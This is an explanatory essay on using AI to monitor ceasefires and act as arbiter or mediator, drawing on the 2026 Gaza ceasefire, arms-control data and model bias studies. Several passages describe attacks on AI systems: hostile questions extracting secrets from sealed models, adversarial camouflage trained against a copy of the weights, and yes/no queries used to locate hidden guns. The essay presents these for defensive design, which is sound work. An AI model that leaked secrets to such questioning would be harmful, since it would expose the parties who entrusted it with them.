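On 18 November 2026, Israeli tanks crossed the Yellow Line into central Gaza. Israel said the operation was aimed at "Hamas infrastructure", and Hamas called it a violation (al-Mughrabi and Issa, 2026, *Israel launches ground operation in central Gaza, dozens flee*). Both sides agreed that Israeli troops were west of the line but disagreed about whether Israel was entitled to be there, so better cameras would not have settled the matter.

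The Board of Peace had warned the UN Security Council the day before that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026), citing an Israeli official and two other sources, reported that Mladenov then told Netanyahu the Board might have to give up its mandate if Israel did not start meeting its commitments.

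On 30 November Mladenov told the Security Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments and that Hamas's promise to disarm had yet to be tested. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments* reports that Netanyahu thanked him, repeated the demand that Hamas disarm, and defended the Israeli strikes that Mladenov had asked him to stop. In one step forward, Israel had just signed an agreement on the status of the stabilisation force, which cleared the way for a first deployment.

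### When suppliers stop selling satellite images

Outsiders could use sharp satellite images to check where Israeli troops are relative to the Yellow Line. For much of 2026, however, researchers could not buy such images of Gaza from American companies. The US government had asked the companies to restrict images of the Middle East because it feared Iran would use them to target American troops. The restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as American bases, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The article summarises an opinion piece by the journalist Zach Toombs and Ollie Ballinger, whose radar method for finding damaged buildings came up earlier.

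Planet Labs told its customers that it was restricting access at the government's request. Another company, Vantor, had started earlier and said it was following its own policies. Ballinger points out that the US government is these companies' largest customer, so its requests have a lot of influence. Planet had partly restored access by the time Ballinger and Toombs wrote.

The fear was plausible, but the U.S. government had other interests in the images. Early in the war with Iran, journalists had used them to help show that American bases were more heavily damaged than the Trump administration had acknowledged. The United States also leads the monitoring of the Gaza ceasefire, so one government could influence both the official monitor and the images outsiders would need to check its work.

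Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other suppliers soon offered images of the same places. A ceasefire monitor could buy those images, but a party that distrusted China might then reject the evidence. Free radar images are too coarse to locate a tank.

A mission can reduce this risk before it begins by signing contracts with suppliers in several countries. It could also keep its own archive, so that it would still have the earlier images if a supplier withdrew. The agreement could allow a fixed delay of, say, three days for images that might expose troops, so that the parties would know in advance what they could see and when.

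### What treaties show about who inspects whom

An international institution can own some of its equipment and employ its own analysts, though it still depends on its member states. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that might inform a future treaty on AI. The data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In some, the parties inspect each other. In others, the inspectors come from an organisation that the treaty creates or one that already exists.

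Treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among several states use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, almost ten times as often. The data cover only 99 mechanisms, so the 4.9% represents at most four cases, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. But the general pattern makes sense, because two states need only one arrangement for mutual inspection, while 100 states would need 4,950 if every pair made its own.

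Inspection can work well between enemies when it is mutual. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived next to the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. Each government had agreed to the other's inspectors and had something to lose by expelling them. South Korea's cameras in the DMZ operate without such an agreement.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. This is plausible, but the figures show only who carried out inspections, not whether the accused accepted the results.

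Institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other, so they are the most likely to have large amounts of footage for AI to analyse, as the IAEA already does. The table compares the powers of a test-ban institution with those in the other cases.

| | South Korea's system | Paris plan for Ukraine | Gaza roadmap | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
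| Who runs the monitoring | South Korea's military | The United States | The verification committee | Host states and the CTBTO |
| Who sees the raw data | South Korea's military | Not yet settled | Not public | All signatory states |
| Who judges | South Korea | Ukraine's allies | The Board, the guarantors and the stabilisation force | Each government for itself |
| How the accused can contest a finding | No agreed procedure | Russia has no seat | Neither side has a seat | By analysing the same data |

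Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically avoided asking for a special inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. For an AI treaty, they propose that certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A ceasefire agreement could, for example, require the monitor to open an inquiry whenever two sensors detect a shell, whether or not any government wants one. The alarms should trigger only an inquiry, because many of them will be false.

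### How a joint commission could handle one alarm

No ceasefire body is known to have ruled on an alarm raised by software, so the following case is invented. The two armies on the river have a three-member joint commission, with one member from each army and a chair from a country both accept. At 02:14 one night, the microphones and seismometer indicate that a shell has landed in the southern village. In thermal video recorded three minutes earlier, the shared software also finds what may be a gun in a wood on the northern side.

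Within ten minutes, the monitor's duty officer sends both armies the same notice. It gives the time, the place and the sensors that raised the alarm, but doesn't name a culprit. The southern commander has a reason to wait before firing back, and the northern commander can find out whether one of his crews fired. The officer also saves the original recordings and gives both armies copies.

The northern army runs its own software on the video and says the object is a tractor pulling a tree trunk. A human analyst cannot tell what it is. The next morning, a team with members from both armies visits the village and the wood. It finds a fresh crater, fragments of an artillery shell and some wheel tracks, but no gun.

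The north could contest the accusation in several ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| What the north might argue | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|
| No shell landed | The crater, the fragments and the seismic record |
| The shell came from somewhere else | The shape of the crater, a radar track, the sound of the gun |
| Someone else fired it from the wood | Who controlled the wood that night, interviews, the unit's records |
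| The agreement allowed the shot | The text of the agreement and any advance notice |

Sensors are most useful for the first two arguments. The commission needs access to people and documents for the third. The fourth is a matter of interpretation, so a more accurate classifier would not help.

The commission should therefore vote on each point separately. All three members might agree that a shell landed and that nobody has established who gave the order, while only the chair and the southern member conclude that it came from the wood. If they voted only on whether the north had violated the ceasefire, the northern member would probably say no, and the commission would not record the points on which everyone agreed.

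If the commission decides by consensus, the accused army can block any finding. If a majority is enough and each army's member always sides with his own army, the chair decides every dispute. The armies would then care more about who the chair was than about a few percentage points in the monitor's accuracy. A compromise would require consensus for a penalty but let the chair publish the facts after three days, with any dissent attached. In this case, the commission might ask the north to investigate its crews and agree to a camera facing the wood.

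The commission also needs to hear complaints about events the software missed. Suppose a small drone drops a grenade on a southern trench and no sensor reports it. If the commission considered only automated alarms, armies could in practice use any weapon the sensors missed. Either army should be able to complain without an alarm and ask for all the recordings from that hour.

An army could abuse its right to file complaints by filing hundreds of them. The agreement could limit each side to, say, ten a week, not counting those the commission upheld, much as tennis players keep a challenge that succeeds. Upheld complaints would also show the monitor violations it had missed, which it could use to improve the software.

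## AI as a neutral third party

The chair of a joint commission can end up deciding every dispute, and the armies may struggle to agree on a person or country for that job. An AI system could serve as a neutral third party, a monitor or arbiter that both sides accept as favouring neither, because it has no troops, border or election to win. However, people built the system and produced the text and images it learned from, and some of those people took a side in the war. How much the system's origins matter depends on the job it is given.

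### Sensor, arbiter and mediator

A sensor reports events, an arbiter decides what they mean under the agreement, and a mediator proposes terms that the parties have not thought of or have not dared to suggest.

| Role | Example from the river | What an army has to trust | How it can protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A shell landed in the village at 02:14 | That the recordings are genuine and the software treats both armies alike | Search the same recordings with its own software |
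| Arbiter | The north broke the agreement | The facts, and also the reading of the text | Appeal, or reject the ruling |
| Mediator | Both armies move back another 5 km and reopen the bridge | That its secrets are safe and the terms do not favour the enemy | Reject the proposal |

An army that doubts a sensor can look for a crater, but physical evidence cannot settle a dispute over what the agreement means. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, nor could it determine how many inspections to require. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept.

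A mediator must also be trusted to keep secrets. It works best if both sides tell it what they want and what they would give up, which is information their opponent would like to have. If the mediator makes a bad proposal, either side can refuse it, but a leak can't be undone.

### The same rule for every incident

A good arbiter would treat a northern gun and a southern gun alike in the same circumstances. This is easier to test in software than in a person. The armies could take the files on 200 past incidents, swap the words "north" and "south" throughout, and run both versions through the software. If the ruling changed in 30 cases, then 15% of the rulings depended on which army was accused. The test would work less well on a human chair, who would recognise the second version of a case and make sure to give the same answer.

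Even an arbiter that passed this test could not make up for sensors that detect one army's weapons better than the other's.

A commission that meets once a week cannot read the files on several hundred alarms a day, but an AI arbiter could give a provisional opinion on each within minutes, while a commander is still deciding whether to fire back. Those opinions would not necessarily be reliable. Kelly and colleagues found that even the best current models sometimes answer one version of a question correctly and fail another.

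### Examining secrets and then forgetting them

The most original argument for using AI as the arbiter is that software can be erased after it processes secret information. A human arbiter who has studied a map of one army's gun positions will still remember it next year, and may be working for someone else by then.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), from Google and Google DeepMind, develops this idea. It starts from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much either has. Cryptographers solved it in 1982 with a method now called secure multi-party computation, in which the two exchange scrambled messages and learn only the answer. But someone first has to write the question as a circuit of simple logical operations. That is easy for comparing two numbers but infeasible for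 deciding whether a set of orders, maps and photographs shows that an army has withdrawn.

Shumailov and colleagues would instead give both secrets to a machine learning model in a sealed computer that can release only an agreed answer, such as "first" or "second". They set three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one case to the next. Information must flow only along fixed paths, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, instructions and limits are in use. Finally, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In early 2025 they considered all three only partly achievable.

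In one of their cases, a regulator wants to check that a company stores customer data safely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its code. The two agree on a model and an instruction to answer YES only if the data is stored in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in, and they build both into the system. The model can read the company's code and database but cannot change them, and it can output only YES or NO. The regulator never sees the code, but both parties receive the answer if it is YES.

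Two armies could use the same arrangement. The north might refuse to let drones film its rear bases because southern gunners could use the footage to aim. It might agree if the footage went only to a sealed model that could output only whether the number of guns exceeded the agreed limit. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The footage would have to come from the monitor's own cameras, because sealing the model would not stop the north from supplying false maps.

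Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the south chooses the questions. Each YES or NO can halve the area where a gun might be, so 20 answers can narrow an area of 10,000 km² to a square about 100 m wide. The agreement would therefore have to fix in advance the questions and how often anyone may ask them.

### How far the idea has got

Cryptographers can prove what their methods reveal, given certain mathematical assumptions. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative offers weaker guarantees, which depend on how a model behaves. They generated a thousand small networks of points and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a given colouring gave connected points different colours. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved only 14% of all the valid ones, so an arbiter with the same error rate would wrongly find about six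 in seven compliant parties guilty.

That result is out of date, since much stronger models have replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash. Still, Gemini succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring than when it answered directly. This suggests that an AI arbiter should leave exact questions, such as whether a gun is 14.8 or 15.2 km from the river, to ordinary code.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they call the first working version of such a system. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware signs a statement of which program is running there. They found that the system's answers can still reveal private information despite this protection. In one application, where a model answers questions about a private document, hostile questions got three small open models to repeat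 secret details in 57% to 100% of their answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Word-for-word leaks under the same attacks fell to about 1%.

This is a large improvement, but if each hostile question still had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of extracting something. Shumailov and colleagues' stricter design is safer for an arms agreement because limiting the output to YES or NO would stop a model from repeating a secret in words.

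The system is at least fast enough to use. An answer takes about 11 seconds, including the check, or about 40 if it needs rewriting. By comparison, running a model of similar size under multi-party computation takes around five minutes for each fragment of a word.

Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the hardware manufacturer, and name Intel and Nvidia as examples. Both companies are American, so Russia or China would have an obvious objection. The design also does not address side channels, which are clues such as a computation's running time or power use.

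Both armies can fully inspect a model only if they have access to its weights, but that access also gives each army a copy on which to practise evading detection. One army could photograph a gun under a thousand camouflage patterns, run every picture through its copy, and use the pattern that fools the model.

### What models have learned about wars

A secure and well-tested model can still favour one side because of what it learned in training. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, measured this bias in GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They randomly selected 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from a database, then asked the model how many people each strike had killed. They asked about each strike 50 times in each of the conflict's two languages, for a total of 10,000 questions.

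The death tolls the model gave were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 points. The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, it often brought up 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

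Biased newspapers explain only part of this. The death tolls the model gave in Arabic were well above those in Arabic news reports, which roughly matched the database. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model could not match a strike to its death toll and instead used numbers from more famous attacks. Turkish newspapers gave a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may explain the denials.

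GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. A small check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern, but GPT-4 is old too. Monitors should give a model the recordings and documents for the incident rather than rely on what it learned about the war in training. They should submit the case in both languages and send it to a person if the answers differ.

### Whether the maker's nationality matters

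Armies might reasonably reject a model built in an enemy's country or in one of the enemy's allies, much as Russia might reject a US-led monitor. The developer could have hidden something in the model, and the developer's government could demand changes to it. The evidence on unintended bias is less clear.

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tested four models on UN Security Council records. In one test, they falsely told the model that a permanent member had vetoed each of about 650 adopted resolutions, and asked which member it was. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

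| Model and its maker's country | Russia | United States | China | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (France) | 89% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (United States) | 68% | 11% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (China) | 54% | 32% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini (United States) | 37% | 60% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

An American model blamed the United States most often, and the Chinese model blamed China more often than GPT-4o mini did. No model blamed Britain more than a few times.

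Choi and colleagues count all of this as bias because nobody vetoed anything. Russia and the United States have cast the most vetoes, so naming one of them is a sensible guess when there is no other evidence. But guessing this way would be a serious fault in an arbiter. Suppose that the north has fired 80% of the shells so far, and the arbiter blames the north whenever the evidence is thin. It would be right about 80% of the time, but the south could shell on any foggy night and expect the north to be blamed.

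In two other tests, Choi and colleagues compared the models' rankings of the five permanent members with a ranking based on those countries' votes. All four models, including the Chinese one, usually ranked China lower than its votes implied. The French model also ranked France lower than its votes implied on six of seven topics. A developer's nationality therefore seems to be a poor guide to which countries its model favors.

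However, the comparison depends heavily on the baseline, which uses votes on failed drafts and penalises votes against a draft but not abstentions. By this measure, China ranks first of the five on human rights, which many governments would dispute. Two adversaries who wanted to test an arbiter for bias would first have to agree on what counts as an unbiased answer, and that could be as hard as agreeing on the arbiter.

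The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, tested models' foreign policy recommendations without choosing right answers. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about crises, interventions and alliances, then inserted different countries to make 66,473 questions. They put these to seven models in December 2024. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a similar result from an expanded version with eight models.

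A model's size mattered as well as its origin. In scenarios with three options, the smallest Llama model recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than a larger model from the same family. An agreement that named only "Llama" would therefore permit models that differ substantially in how often they recommend force.

These models are two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, because anyone can swap the countries and rerun the questions on a new model. This test would be essential for an AI mediator. If it advised the northern commander to wait after a shelling and the southern commander to respond in kind, it could restart the war.

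### When every copy makes the same mistake

An army that doubts a ruling gains little by asking another copy of the same model, which will probably repeat any mistake. A model from a different developer is a better check, but the Security Council tests suggest that even models from different developers can share some biases.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) warns that ministries and allied governments that buy from the same few suppliers may all fail at once. In a ceasefire, both armies might check the monitor's findings with software built on the same AI model that the monitor uses. If their results matched the monitor's, that would be weak evidence that the monitor was right.

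A tired human chair who misreads a clause gets one case wrong, but a model that misreads it may get every similar case wrong until someone notices. Engineers can, however, correct the model once and rerun all the old cases, which is not possible with a human chair.

Few published tests show how serious these problems are. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Governments may have tested more in secret. Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing the work into small tasks that people can test separately, and having people combine the results. For the commission on the river, a model could find the relevant clause, compare dates and list the evidence for each side. The members would still decide whether the north had broken the agreement.

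### Experiments with AI mediators

Models have had some success at mediation, though between much friendlier opponents. The best-known experiment, from 2024, tested the Habermas Machine, a language model that collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for the whole group. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports that participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's and that the groups moved towards agreement. The experiment concerned differences of opinion, and nobody stood to lose territory.

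Yang and Nyarko's own experiment is closer to a negotiation between opponents. In January 2026, 344 people bargained in pairs over a web address that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half the experiment, any deal was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a better deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

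Both sides accepted the proposals 87% of the time. People in these pairs also rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the two sides had not thought to include.

People might confide in such a mediator because the price is already fixed. Before then, a buyer who urgently needs the address will hide that urgency, because the seller could charge more. Afterwards, the seller can gain little from knowing about it, and revealing it might lead to a quick handover that suits both. If the mediator's proposal is bad, the original deal stands.

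Two armies could sign a basic ceasefire first, then each tell an AI mediator what else they wanted. The northern army might need a pumping station on the southern bank, and the southern army might want a road open for ambulances, but each may have kept quiet for fear that the other would demand too much in return. This looks like one of the better uses for an AI mediator.

It would not work for secrets that matter just as much after the signing, such as the position of a hidden gun, unlike a buyer's deadline, which stops mattering once the price is fixed. The participants also knew that they were not competing for their bonuses, whereas opposing armies do compete. The pairs without the AI had no second chance to improve their deal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI or how much a human mediator could have achieved.

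The job is harder when the parties are hostile. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested models on online quarrels and found their abilities "promising yet uneven". Closed models such as GPT and Claude consistently did better than open ones, but adversaries would want an open model so that they could inspect it. Open models have improved since, but the best still trail the best closed ones.

More modestly, AI could prepare the parties for a human mediator. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each negotiator, all at the same time, and writes a report for the mediator. People often skip this preparation because it takes time and trained mediators are scarce. The mediator would still conduct the talks and could ignore a report that seemed one-sided.

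### Helping two sides commit

Besides finding good terms, each side has to believe that the other will keep them. Commitment is a central topic in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can help people and each other work together. A trusted intermediary can make promises conditional in ways the parties cannot on their own.

Suppose the two armies value the possible outcomes as follows, with the north's score first.

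| | South gives up its guns | South keeps its guns |
|---|---|---|
| North gives up its guns | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North keeps its guns | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The north scores one point more by keeping its guns, whatever the south does. The same is true for the south, so both keep their guns and score 1, although each would score 3 if both disarmed.

Now suppose an intermediary controls two weapons stores. It locks both stores once both armies have delivered their guns. If only one army delivers, the intermediary returns that army's guns at once. An army that takes part can no longer end up with 0. If the other side takes part too, both score 3, and if it doesn't, nothing changes, so taking part is never worse than staying out.

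This intermediary doesn't need to be intelligent if it only has to count guns that everyone can see. Nepal did something similar in 2006 with two weapons stores and human monitors. AI would be useful where the condition takes judgment, such as whether the south has handed over most of its guns. But the intermediary would then also have to detect weapons accurately and judge fairly, and a mistake could leave one army disarmed while the other still has its weapons.

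Promises without an intermediary seem to help somewhat, at least among AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game in which each could attack or do nothing in every round, and any attack ended the game. About 65% of games ended in an attack, but the share fell to 42.5% when the models could communicate. Every game with a fixed last round ended in an attack, as theory predicts. Players have no reason to hold back in the last round, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The game is only a loose guide to what armies would do, but this result is a reason to be wary of ceasefires with a fixed expiry date.

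### Agreements about AI itself

States may also want to verify limits on AI, and some proposals borrow from arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in another centre that both sides had inspected, much like a sealed model on a larger scale. Harack and colleagues expect limits on AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify. Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain amount of computation, and explains where the comparison with weapons fails. A large cluster of chips is visible, as a missile silo is, but it may serve ordinary customers and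 secret military projects at once. The amount of computation is also only a rough measure of what a model can do, so a better algorithm can produce a forbidden ability in a run under the limit. Better AI helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them work out secrets from harmless-looking records, which gives the inspected state a reason to release less. Some nuclear treaties also rested partly on both sides accepting rough equality, whereas a state that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to warn its rival of what it is building.
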